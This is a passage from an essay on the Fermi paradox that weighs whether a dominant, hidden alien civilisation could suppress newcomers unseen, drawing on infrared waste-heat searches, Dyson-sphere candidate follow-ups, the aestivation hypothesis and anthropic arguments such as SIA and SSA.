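Kent's paper helps the hidden ruler argument more with its point that a hiding species may want to eliminate a noisy neighbour, even a harmless one, because the noise could draw a dangerous stranger to the area. Hiding then gives the ruler a reason to suppress others, whereas the usual argument starts with suppression and has trouble explaining why the ruler would hide. This reason applies even if no newcomer could ever catch up with the ruler.

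A ruler worried about noise would choose its trigger by how far away a newcomer could be seen. A civilisation with instruments like ours could not detect our phone networks from another galaxy, so Earth's radio noise might not matter to the ruler, but a project to enclose thousands of stars would matter a great deal. This fits a late trigger, which would leave young species free to communicate among themselves until they start engineering on a scale that others could see.

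Kent briefly describes something very close to the hidden ruler as one of three possible states of our galaxy. In this state, a single predator dominates but stays as stealthy as it can, perhaps alongside species that have escaped its notice. He thinks a rational predator might well behave like this, simply to avoid unnecessary risk. In the second state, cautious predators exist alongside cautious species that stay at home, and in the third, nearly everyone stays at home. He doubts the second would last, since it is hard to see why a predator that had defeated all the others would not become dominant.

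Kent argues that a typical species should be pessimistic about its chances in a fight, because if life is common there are probably older species elsewhere. A first mover is an exception, but it may not know that. Avoiding unnecessary risk is a good reason to hide only if a civilisation gives up little by hiding, and Kent does not estimate how much it would give up.

### Hiding from newcomers and from one's own colonies

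A dominant civilisation that wants to know how young civilisations behave has to stay out of sight, because a species that knows about its ruler will behave differently. Its observations would help it decide how much to fear distant civilisations it has not met. If it had watched 1,000 species and 30 had turned violently expansionist, for example, it could estimate that about 3% of civilisations do so, with a margin of roughly one percentage point.

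Because the ruler stops each species before it grows powerful, studying them would teach it only how weak civilisations behave, and it most needs to know how strong ones behave. It could let a few grow powerful, but those would be the dangerous ones. The wish to study a species therefore explains why a ruler would hide from it up to the trigger much better than it explains why the ruler would hide for ever.

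A ruler could have separate reasons to hide from newcomers and from distant equals, but in practice a ruler that fears distant equals also has reason to hide from newcomers. Any species that knew about the ruler could broadcast the fact, and a secret shared with a thousand species would not last.

Breakaway colonies are a different problem because they already know that the ruler exists. The ruler could still limit the damage by telling each outpost only where its nearest dozen neighbours are. A rebel outpost could then expose or attack only those neighbours, instead of the billions of outposts on a full map.

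Green and Long describe the problems this kind of secrecy causes even within one government. The Pentagon restricts its most sensitive projects to small lists of people, and very few officials can see all the projects. In classified war games, some players have to plan around weapons they know nothing about, which one American war-gamer called "magic pixie dust". An outpost that had never heard of most of the others could not call on them for help or notice if they failed.

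A ruler might benefit from forbidding its colonies to build anything large. Power would stay spread out among the colonies, with none rich enough to rival the capital, and a rebel that started enclosing its star would be easy to spot because the other stars would be untouched. In *UFOs*, Hanson suggests several reasons why a civilisation might ban large visible changes, including environmental values, easier regulation and a central government's desire to protect its own power and status.

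Such a ban may be the neatest answer to the dilemma, because a ruler that imposed it could be entirely dominant, fear nobody, and still be inconspicuous as a by-product of keeping order at home. But that ruler would have no particular reason to conceal its probes or to stay silent when a newcomer calls, so the ban explains why the sky looks untouched but not why nobody can detect the ruler.

### Hiding only while expanding

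A ruler might also hide from species it is about to reach, to keep them from fleeing. *Hidden universal expansion*, a blog post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers a species that sees an expanding civilisation's engineering before the ships arrive. The species could not win a fight, but with a century's warning it could rush to develop advanced AI, collect most of its sun's energy and launch ships at a large fraction of light speed. The expanding civilisation might never catch these ships, and over billions of years those who escaped could develop weapons of their own.

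Armstrong concludes that an expanding civilisation should put off conspicuous projects until it has surrounded everyone who might run. How much this matters depends on its speed. If its ships travel at a fraction v of light speed and leave at the same time as the first light from its projects, a species d light-years away gets d/v − d years of warning. At any moment, the ships have yet to reach a fraction 1 − v³ of the volume the light has reached.

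| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning at 1,000 light-years (years) | Share of the space reached by the light that is still ahead of the ships |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 87.5% |
| 90% | 110 | 27% |
| 99% | 10 | 3% |

If a civilisation expanded at 99% of light speed, only species more than about 9,900 light-years away would get a century's warning, so hiding would gain it very little. At a tenth of light speed, anyone with a good telescope would have thousands of years to prepare.

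There may be no other civilisation around to see the expansion coming, though. If the Galaxy produces 1,000 civilisations over 5 billion years and the first expands at a tenth of light speed, the average star gets about 400,000 years of warning. The chance that any civilisation arises at the right time and place to use that warning is about 8%. Runaways would be a serious worry only if there were 10,000 civilisations or more, or if the dominant civilisation went on to other galaxies, where the warnings would last for millions of years.

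One reader of Armstrong's post asked why the expanding civilisation wouldn't attack each planet without warning by firing a self-copying machine at it. Armstrong answered that the next species along might see the destruction, and that he wasn't convinced such an attack could be both quick and discreet. Another reader thought that competition at the frontier would reward speed over stealth, and that civilisations would be more likely to hide the territory behind it, where they have the most to lose.

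The motive is also temporary, as Armstrong recognises. He had just helped to propose that civilisations expand quickly and then sleep until the universe is colder, when each calculation will take less energy. He sees no good reason for the sleepers to be invisible, since they should at least have machines gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies. He can easily justify a civilisation hiding until its ships arrive, but finds permanent hiding hard to justify. If a hidden ruler were already in the Solar System, its ships would have arrived long ago and this motive would no longer apply.

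### A ruler that lets itself be glimpsed

Hanson's *UFOs* describes a ruler that hides only partly. He wrote it in 2021 to show that unidentified flying objects could be alien craft without contradicting the rest of science, but he does not claim that they are. No evidence establishes that aliens have ever visited Earth. The story is useful because it is a rare attempt to explain how a ruler could be secretive and yet influence the species it rules.

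The ruler in the story is the first civilisation to arise among the Sun's sibling stars. It wants humans to obey its ban on remaking planets and stars, but it values something about us and would rather not kill or enslave us. Social animals tend to copy those with high status, so it tries to make us see it as the most impressive member of our own tribe. It stays nearby, shows off machines with astonishing abilities and never does any harm. We are supposed to work out that such powerful beings have left the stars alone, conclude that they have a rule against changing them, and adopt the rule ourselves.

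Hanson also explains why these aliens never introduce themselves. Once they started talking, we would ask about their history, habits and plans, and we would probably hate some of the answers, since humans take offence even at each other's customs. Refusing to answer a question would show us that the answer was bad. Brief glimpses avoid this problem and reveal nothing about how the craft work or where the bases are.

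Green and Long recommend a similar compromise for secret weapons, showing what a weapon can do while concealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false details about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. A ruler could use the same method to impress a young species without teaching it anything, and a distant civilisation of equal power would not see a few lights in one planet's sky.

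But the Soviets knew who had built the aircraft and what would provoke their use. Hanson's aliens do not communicate the rule at all. Schelling's requirement that the victim of a threat know what is wanted applies almost as strongly to imitation. People have reported strange objects in the sky since at least the 1940s, and humans have since landed on the Moon and started planning settlements on Mars without noticing any lesson against expansion.

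## Whether such a civilisation could stay undetected

Hanson's aliens deliberately let people glimpse them. P5 requires more concealment, since the ruler has to stay unseen while it watches newcomers and stops them, and every machine it uses for this gives off heat. Astronomers have searched for such heat for decades. Their results are already evidence against a ruler that captures most of the starlight in its territory, but hardly any evidence against one that leaves the stars alone and runs only guard posts.

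### Why using energy gives off heat

A factory in orbit might turn sunlight into electricity, electricity into motion and, through friction, motion into heat. It warms until it radiates as much energy as it takes in. For a plain dark body at Earth's distance from the Sun, this happens at about 278 kelvin (5 °C).

The wavelength at which a warm body shines most strongly, in micrometres, is about 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvin. The Sun's surface is at 5,800 kelvin, so it shines most strongly at 0.5 micrometres, which is visible light. Structures around the Sun at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, would glow most strongly at roughly 10 micrometres, in the infrared.

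According to *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), a civilisation can keep the energy it absorbs from coming out as heat only by storing it or sending it away in a narrow beam, and neither method can handle a star's whole output for long. Chemical storage holds about one electronvolt per atom, so a mass of hydrogen equal to Jupiter's would be full after storing all the Sun's light for about 15 years.

### Searches of other galaxies

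If a civilisation enclosed most of the stars in a galaxy, the whole galaxy would be unusually bright in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for such galaxies with the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a NASA satellite that mapped the sky at four infrared wavelengths. None of the roughly 100,000 galaxies examined turns more than 85% of its starlight into infrared radiation at these wavelengths. For fifty of them the share may exceed 50%, but these are presumably forming many new stars, which warm the surrounding dust and make it glow at the same wavelengths.

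Dust is the main problem for every search for waste heat. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) counted all the light that WISE saw at 12 and 22 micrometres from each of 19,617 nearby galaxies as possible waste heat, including any from dust. This gives an upper limit for each galaxy, typically 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours, depending on the assumed temperature of the waste heat. They conclude that at most one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 turns 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 kelvin. If the true share were that high, a search of 18,600 galaxies would have a 5% chance of finding none.

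Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that these ceilings come from comparing every galaxy with the same typical amount of starlight. The method also leaves out galaxies whose colours suggest a burst of star formation or an active black hole, and a galaxy that hosts such a civilisation might look like one of those. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with these galaxies included, however, their overall limits hardly changed.

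Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust, black hole and possible waste heat of 129 galaxies, using 24 wavelength bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. The wide range helps distinguish dust from a swarm of machines, because dust that glows in the infrared also reddens the starlight passing through it, while a swarm need not. When they added artificial waste heat to the data, the method could detect swarms that captured 4% to 5% of the light in galaxies with little star formation. None of the real galaxies showed signs of a swarm. In a typical galaxy with little star formation and no dominant active black hole, a swarm consistent with the data would capture less than 0.3% of the light.

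The population limits treat each galaxy as a separate trial. But in the model by Hanson and colleagues, one civilisation could hold a million galaxies, and half the galaxies in Huang's sample are within about 280 million light-years. They might all belong to the same civilisation. If so, the survey shows that this civilisation does not use much starlight, but shows almost nothing about civilisations elsewhere.

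### Seven stars with too much infrared

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years for partly built Dyson spheres and found seven with unexplained infrared radiation at 12 and 22 micrometres. All seven are M dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three-quarters of the stars near the Sun. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), also in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven more closely and found nothing else unusual about them and no sign that they were young enough to have warm dust left over from their formation.

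Most of the extra infrared light now seems to come from galaxies far behind the candidate stars. The WISE telescope blurs together everything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so light from a dusty galaxy can appear to come from a star in front of it. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star, and looked for hidden companions in radio surveys and deeper images. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) observed two of the stars with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope.

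| Candidate | Temperature of the supposed structure (kelvin) | Share of starlight it would capture | Result of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 | 8% | Radio source nearby, probably a galaxy |
| B | 275 | 7% | Background source that also emits radio waves |
| C | 187 | 14% | Another object 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 | 16% | Webb found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | 180 | 8% | Webb found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
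| F | 176 | 17% | No clear sign of contamination |
| G | 100 | 13% | Galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds away |

Candidate F may not survive either. The position test found no clear fault with D or E, yet Webb found a galaxy behind each.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original study underestimated the number of false alarms. It put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star at about 1 in 80,000, then applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But some of those stars were detected only because a galaxy behind them made them look bright. Across all 5 million stars, the same chance gives about 60. That figure is too high, since the other checks would have rejected many of them, but it shows that seven coincidences need no special explanation.

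The project began with stars visible in ordinary light, so it would have missed any that were completely enclosed.

### A ruler that leaves the stars alone

Guard posts would emit almost nothing that these searches could detect. Suppose the ruler has 2 billion of them, roughly the number it needs if its weapons travel at a tenth of light speed. If each post uses a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, together they use about five billionths of the Sun's output. For a galaxy like ours, the 0.3% limit is more than 10 million billion times higher than that.

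A single outpost would be just as hard to find. WISE could at best have seen a gigawatt outpost at room temperature from about three times the Earth–Sun distance, given the sensitivity that Griffith and colleagues report for its 12-micrometre band. The nearest star is about 80,000 times further away than that. Even close up, the outpost would resemble a warm asteroid 800 metres across.

Equally advanced civilisations in other galaxies would also struggle to detect the outpost. A telescope in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, with a mirror 1,000 kilometres along each side, would catch about one photon from the outpost every day and a half, mixed in with the light of billions of stars. P5 is therefore fairly safe against observers in other galaxies if the ruler runs only guard posts. The danger comes from anyone living in the same planetary system as a guard post.

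A ruler that hides gives up nearly all the energy it could have had. The table compares several hidden rulers with an open one, which could achieve 23.7 tenfold increases in energy. It again counts each tenfold increase as equally valuable. The last column gives the chance of destruction that hiding would have to remove to be worthwhile.

| What the hidden ruler uses | Tenfold increases over humanity | Share of an open ruler's total | Hiding pays if it removes a risk above |
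|---|---|---|---|
| Outposts only | 5.0 | 21% | 79% |
| All the light of one star | 13.3 | 56% | 44% |
| All the light of 1,000 stars | 16.3 | 69% | 31% |
| A thousandth of the Galaxy's light | 20.7 | 87% | 13% |

A civilisation using a thousandth of the Galaxy's light would be only three times below the detection limit that human astronomers have reached for some galaxies, and its equals presumably have better telescopes. If it enclosed only a thousand stars, observers in other galaxies could not detect them against the light of the whole galaxy. A civilisation in the same galaxy could see each one as a strong infrared source with no visible star, although old stars wrapped in dust can look similar.

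### Ways to hide the heat

Burying an outpost would make it harder to recognise. A gigawatt machine at the centre of a 10-kilometre asteroid in the asteroid belt would warm the surface by only about 3 degrees. Astronomers cannot predict an asteroid's temperature that closely, because they do not know exactly how much sunlight it reflects.

Low power limits how much the outpost can do quickly. To launch 100 tonnes of projectiles at half the speed of light, it would have to store all its power for 44,000 years, whereas a newcomer might become dangerous within 200. It would do better to redirect an asteroid. Throwing a thousandth of a 10-kilometre asteroid's mass into space at 1 kilometre per second would take about 16 years of the outpost's power and change the asteroid's speed by 1 metre per second. A century later, the asteroid would be 3 million kilometres from where it would otherwise have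 been, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

*Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) considers a different low-power source, the energy of a star's rotation. Taking half of it over a billion years would yield about 10¹⁸ watts, far too little for infrared surveys to notice. But the star's rotation would slow, which astronomers can measure. The paper's search of data from the Kepler space telescope found two candidates, though sharper images are needed to rule out confusion with neighbouring objects.

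A civilisation could also enclose only dim, long-lived stars. Curtis and colleagues attribute this proposal to the astronomer Brian Lacki, who pointed out that a galaxy's few brightest stars produce most of its light. If 75 billion M dwarfs in our galaxy gave off an average of 1% of the Sun's light each, enclosing them all would capture about 2.5% of the Galaxy's starlight. That is eight times the typical limit for galaxies with little star formation, and enclosing them would also alter the Galaxy's colours.

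Directing waste heat away from an observer works well if the civilisation knows where the observer is. An outpost watching one planet could keep a cold shield towards it and radiate the other way. Directing heat is risky if observers could be anywhere. At a fixed temperature, a flat radiator that shines into only 1% of the sky needs about 25 times the usual area, and anyone in that 1% sees it about 25 times as bright. If a million galaxies had observers, about 10,000 of them would be in the beam.

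Cold machinery can compute more with the same energy, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature. Garrett calculates that a computer at 10 kelvin could do 30 times as much per joule as one at 300 kelvin. It could reach such temperatures without refrigeration by staying far from its star. But cold surfaces radiate weakly, so they have to be very large. Radiating one watt takes about a thousandth of a square metre at 300 kelvin and 425 square metres at 12 kelvin. The same power use still produces the same total heat, at longer wavelengths. Garrett thinks existing surveys of nearby stars could already reveal a source of about 10²⁰ watts, which would be 50 times as powerful as the ruler's whole network of outposts.

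Remote locations are better suited to a guard post than to a large civilisation. A post at 550 times the Earth–Sun distance would see the inner planets with a delay of only three days. Sunlight there is so weak that collecting a gigawatt would require collectors covering about the area of Great Britain, so the post would probably carry its own fuel and would eventually need more.

**Fast-moving settlements** are the strangest option. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) proposes them as a way for people with ordinary lifespans to keep a galaxy-wide civilisation together, not as a way to hide. On a ship travelling 1.5 metres per second below the speed of light, time passes 10,000 times more slowly than it does outside, so the crew could cross the Galaxy in about nine years of their own time. A moving settlement is hard to locate, and a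 million years outside would last only a century on board, which might help a civilisation to keep one policy.

Such a ruler could not stand guard itself, however, because the 200 years it has to deal with a newcomer would pass for it in a week, and the 12,000 years from the first farms to spaceflight in little more than a year. Reiss and Feng see how quickly enemies could arise, and how fragile the ships would be, as a strong motive for the dark forest. A dust grain weighing a milligram would hit a ship with the energy of about 200 kilotonnes of TNT. The ships would also be conspicuous. Even in thin interstellar gas, with one atom per cubic centimetre, a ship would need about 4,500 gigawatts per square metre of its front to keep up its speed, unless the crew could push the gas aside. Reiss and Feng expect a galaxy-wide fleet to need the resources of a civilisation that commands a whole star's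 output, and that energy would also end up as heat.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation might leave the stars unused because it is waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that early civilisations are doing this, and call it aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. The cosmic background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest effective temperature, near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so the same fuel will then support about 10³⁰ times as much computation. The mass of Earth, saved until then, would support more computation than the whole observable universe would if burned today.

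Sandberg and colleagues come close to the hidden ruler argument. They assume that a civilisation matures long before its rivals, spreads over a large region and keeps control of it. Before going dormant, it would leave automatic guards to keep out invaders and stop young civilisations from wasting its resources, for example by banning self-copying probes. The guards would need very little energy, and a slowly growing stock of spare copies could keep them going indefinitely. The civilisation would be hard to detect even if it did not try to hide, because it would give off little heat while dormant.

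Letting the stars shine in the meantime would waste little of the energy available to a civilisation that could convert matter into energy directly. The authors calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light during its life. The civilisation might be more concerned about very massive stars, which collapse into black holes. The authors suggest that it might prevent such stars from forming, and that astronomers could notice the shortage. But massive stars are common in galaxies that are forming stars, including ours.

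Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait. Erasing information moves disorder somewhere else, and the aestivation hypothesis assumes that it has to go into the background radiation, but it could go into ordinary matter instead. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasing, and the cold object can absorb the disorder, until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how far the two objects were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the background. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such temperature difference.

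Bennett and colleagues test this in a simplified model that leaves out some effects of cosmic expansion, but their main point is convincing, and it reverses the advice to wait. A star shining into empty space constantly wastes a temperature difference that a civilisation could use. An ambitious civilisation should therefore take control of as much matter as it can, and soon, which would make it easy to detect. The idea of small, durable guards does not require anyone to be asleep, but without the reward for waiting, the dominant civilisation again needs fear or some other motive to leave the stars alone.

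### Whether suppression would leave traces

An attack could be visible even if the attacker is not. The table lists the estimated energy that several methods of attack release at a planet like Earth and compares it with the Sun's output.

| Method | Energy released (joules) | Time the Sun takes to emit as much | What a distant observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging rockets | Very little | Almost none | Nothing |
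| 100 tonnes of projectiles at half light speed | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 4 millionths of a second | Smoke and dust in the air, then no more industrial pollution |
| A 10-kilometre asteroid at 20 kilometres per second | 2 × 10²³ | Half a thousandth of a second | The same, but with an apparently natural cause |
| Blowing the planet apart | 2 × 10³² | A week | A cloud of warm dust around the star |

Only the last of these would produce a flash that stood out against the star. To detect the others, an observer would need to have been studying the planet's air beforehand. Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel would disappear within days, but some chlorofluorocarbons would last for about a century, slowly declining with nobody left to make more.

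Blowing up planets would be a poor choice for a dominant civilisation trying to stay hidden. A laser that could destroy a planet in an instant would emit about as much power as 1% of the Galaxy's stars combined while it fired. Vidal and colleagues mention speculation that a civilisation could use a Dyson sphere as a directed-energy weapon. Such a sphere would glow in the infrared for as long as it existed.

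The debris would glow as well. Zackrisson and colleagues discuss stars whose warm dust gives off more than 1% as much light as the star itself. Astronomers usually attribute this dust to collisions between planets or moons. A destroyed planet might look similar, so a single dusty star would not prove an attack. Such dust clouds would also be rare. If the Galaxy produced 1,000 civilisations over 5 billion years, the dominant civilisation smashed the planet of each, and the dust lasted a million years, an average of 0.2 such clouds would exist at any time.

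A hidden ruler's victims would be best placed to detect it. A ruler that waits until a species launches an interstellar probe has to destroy the probe in flight, while its builders are tracking it. One lost probe would look like an accident, but if every probe fell silent at about the same distance from home, the builders would begin to suspect a common cause, and they could still broadcast their suspicions by radio.

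## What our own existence says about the argument

Humanity may be one of the species a hidden ruler is watching, and our clearest evidence about this is that we still exist. Under P6, everything we observe, including our own planet, is what such a ruler would leave for us to observe. Microbes, and later plants, have been putting oxygen into Earth's air for more than two billion years. The gas would react away if they stopped, so anyone able to take a spectrum of Earth has had plenty of time to notice that something lives here. We have also been sending radio signals since 1895, and nobody has attacked us.

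### Why Earth is still intact

Our existence comes close to refuting the version of the argument that relies on deadly probes. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong 2013), a conference poster on the game theory of such probes, concluded that even slowly multiplying ones would very probably have destroyed us by now if they could destroy civilisations elsewhere. Machines that spread at a thousandth of light speed on average, including stops to build copies, would cross the Galaxy in 100 million years. Earth has shown visible signs of life for more than two billion years.

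Lane makes the same objection to the dark forest hypothesis. A civilisation that cared only about its own survival could easily find and destroy others before they had any technology. Many planets that might have produced such a civilisation are billions of years older than ours, and we have not hidden. Our survival is therefore a good argument against the existence of civilisations that attack at the first sign of life.

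A century of radio is a much weaker test. An outpost whose weapons travel at a tenth of light speed needs 11 years for each light-year of distance to detect our signals and strike us. Our survival since 1895 therefore rules out only outposts within about 12 light-years that would attack on detecting our first radio signals. If they need signals as strong as those we began sending in the 1960s, it rules out only outposts within about 6 light-years.

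Lane's answer is a late trigger, which would let a civilisation go on learning from a living planet for as long as it could still end the danger. This fits our survival, but ruling out earlier triggers makes a hidden ruler less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden ruler of some kind, and that it is equally likely to act on life, radio, spaceflight or an interstellar probe. A ruler that acted on life would have killed us long ago, and one that acted on spaceflight and had machines in the Solar System has had since 1957 to respond. A radio trigger is still possible only if the outposts are far away. Leaving that case aside, only the 5% assigned to the interstellar probe remains.

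The dominant civilisation might instead have started expanding too recently to have reached us, in which case it does not yet control our region. Machines moving at 1% of light speed would cross the Galaxy in 10 million years, so they would need to have set out within the last 10 million years. If they were equally likely to set out at any time in the past 5 billion years, the chance that they left so recently is 1 in 500.

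Another reply is that we could not have found ourselves on a destroyed planet. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* illustrates this kind of selection bias with traffic. If two lanes are equally long but one takes twice as long to drive, a driver who uses both spends two-thirds of her time in the slow one, so she will usually be there when she wonders about her luck, even if nothing has singled her out.

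Suppose deadly probes overlook one living planet in a thousand. If they exist, everyone who asks why their planet survived lives on an overlooked one, so our survival seems to be no evidence for or against them. But the probes would also have made a planet like ours a thousand times less likely to produce anyone to ask. Whether that counts against their existence is disputed, and the case for a hidden ruler depends heavily on the answer.

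Berezin uses the selection effect to explain why we came first. He prefers this to theories that Earth is a rare kind of planet, because it needs no further assumptions. But the same reasoning applies equally to planets that a dominant civilisation has spared. It guarantees that we live on a surviving planet but doesn't explain why that planet survived.

It also leaves some things unexplained. *Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter*, a blog post, considers civilisations that fill space at nearly the speed of light and leave no room for others. Nobody would live to see one of them up close, but a civilisation still at our stage would be harmless and visible, and a selection effect cannot explain why we see none of those. (A reader replied that our telescopes could detect such a civilisation only within a few light-years.)

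The age of the universe is another difficulty. The volume of space and time from which such an expansion could have reached a given place grows with the fourth power of the universe's age. If half of all places were untouched after 7 billion years, only one in 65,000 would be untouched after 14 billion. Observers who exist only through this kind of luck should mostly find themselves in a younger universe than ours. Neither difficulty arises if the dominant civilisation lets young species live.

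### Whether existing is evidence of company

The simplest alternative to a hidden ruler is that we are alone. Suppose this has a prior probability of 0.5 and a hidden ruler with a late trigger has 0.05. Under both hypotheses, Earth is intact and the sky is silent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay at 10 to 1 in favour of our being alone.

But suppose there are 100 times as many civilisations at our stage if the ruler exists as there are if we are alone. To see whether that matters, imagine that an experimenter tosses a coin. On heads she creates one person in a closed room, and on tails she creates a hundred people in a hundred closed rooms. You wake up in one of these rooms, knowing all this. You could say tails is 50% likely, because somebody was going to wake up either way. Or you could say it is 100/101, about 99%, because tails gave you a hundred times as many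 chances to exist.

The 99% answer follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Sandberg and colleagues define as reasoning as if we were picked at random from all possible observers. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) limits the draw to observers who actually exist, and gives 50%. Olson (2020) explains in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that SIA favours theories that make our existence more likely, while SSA favours theories that make us typical of the observers who exist.

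With SIA, the weight for being alone is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the weight for the ruler is 0.05 × 100 = 5. This moves the odds on the ruler from 10 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour, without any new astronomical evidence.

The best-known objection to SIA is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the choice to two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people feel that this reasoning is wrong. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* accepts it and applies it to the real question of whether rocks can carry life from star to star. If they can, there may be a billion times as many civilisations,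 so we probably live in a universe where they do. It seems odd to conclude this without studying whether rocks can carry life.

SSA has an unwelcome consequence too. If you draw ball number 7 from an urn that contains either ten numbered balls or a million, you should bet on ten, because that draw is 100,000 times more likely with ten balls. In the doomsday argument, each person's place in the order of human births is like the number on the ball, so being among the first hundred billion or so people suggests that there will not be many more. SIA cancels this conclusion exactly, because a longer human future also contains more people you might have been. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments that philosophers have offered for SIA on its own merits and finds them flawed or at best inconclusive.

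The effect of the self-indication assumption (SIA) depends on which observers are counted. Sandberg and colleagues note that SIA supports their idea of sleeping civilisations, which would eventually contain enormous numbers of observers. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) uses a narrower version that counts only observers with information like ours. In that version, the ruler's own population doesn't make the ruler's existence more probable, and only the young species under it count.

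Even someone who accepts SIA should be careful about the factor of 100. The scenario has many civilisations at our stage because life and intelligence are common in it, not because the dominant civilisation creates them. Any other theory in which life and intelligence are common gains just as much. The table adds one such theory and gives each of the three its share of their total probability.

| Theory | Prior | Civilisations at our stage | Share under SSA | Share under SIA |
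|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are alone | 0.50 | 1 | 77% | 3% |
| Hidden ruler with a late trigger | 0.05 | 100 | 8% | 32% |
| Many civilisations, none able to travel between stars | 0.10 | 100 | 15% | 65% |

SIA is a strong argument against our being alone, but it doesn't change the odds between the ruler and the planet-bound civilisations, which stay at 2 to 1. Someone who thought SIA had a 20% chance of being the right rule could take a weighted average of the two columns, which would give the ruler a probability of about 13%.

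### The case for quiet rulers

*Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) presents the quiet expansionist model, and both rules favour it over loud civilisations. Young species can still arise under quiet rule, so a universe with more quiet regions has more observers at our stage, and SIA therefore favours the model.

SSA helps in a different way, by suggesting where we are in a universe that contains both quiet and loud civilisations. Suppose quiet civilisations hold 40% of space, loud ones 40%, and the remaining 20% is empty. If new species arise at the same rate per volume in quiet territory and empty space, and never in loud territory, two-thirds of them live under a quiet ruler, and we should expect to be among them.

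Vinding adds that SIA also favours the quiet model, plausibly by orders of magnitude, over the view that advanced civilisations are too rare and far apart ever to meet. He cautions that arguments of this kind are notoriously hard to assess, and that this one compares a few simple models without showing that any of them is likely in absolute terms.

The support from SIA can become absurdly strong. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) compares universes in which a civilisation appears once per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so in the most crowded case it would contain a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have tried to colonise our galaxy. Finnveden therefore rejects that case, and SIA then favours the middle one over the emptiest by a factor of 10¹⁰. He concludes that if we ever leave the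 Galaxy, we should expect to find 95% of the space we can reach already colonised.

If a ruler is hiding, somebody could have colonised our galaxy without our knowing, so the reason for rejecting the crowded case disappears. SIA then favours the crowded universe over the middle one by another factor of 10¹⁰. Even a hidden ruler with a prior probability of one in a million would end up favoured by 10,000 to 1. SIA can make almost any far-fetched idea nearly certain if it involves enough observers, which is a good reason to trust SIA less. Counting observers can greatly change how an explanation is judged. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* rates an early obstacle, such as a very difficult origin of life, as highly plausible in itself but disfavoured by the more plausible theories of how to count observers.

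Rejecting SIA does not entirely avoid its consequences, because some theories of rational choice lead to the same behaviour, as Finnveden points out. If a crowded universe contains 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations that reason as we do as a less crowded one, our decision is made 10¹⁰ times as often there, so anyone who wants the best total outcome should choose as if the universe were crowded. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* runs the model of loud civilisations under SIA, under SSA and under a decision-based approach like this one, and notes that Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used SSA.

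Our date in cosmic history is evidence for loud civilisations. Small stars will shine for trillions of years, so if they can support civilisations, most civilisations should arise long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain why we are early by supposing that loud civilisations will fill space and prevent later ones from arising. A quiet ruler that lets young species arise would not prevent them. Vinding replies that small stars may never produce civilisations, in which case we are not early. He adds that a quiet ruler might stop allowing new life once it met a rival at its border. Being alone does not explain our early date either, so this evidence does not change the odds of 10 to 1.

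### Whether the silence needs explaining

People take hidden rulers seriously partly because the silent sky seems to need an explanation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes a strong case that it does not. The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations in the Galaxy is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Most people use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little anybody knows about some of them.

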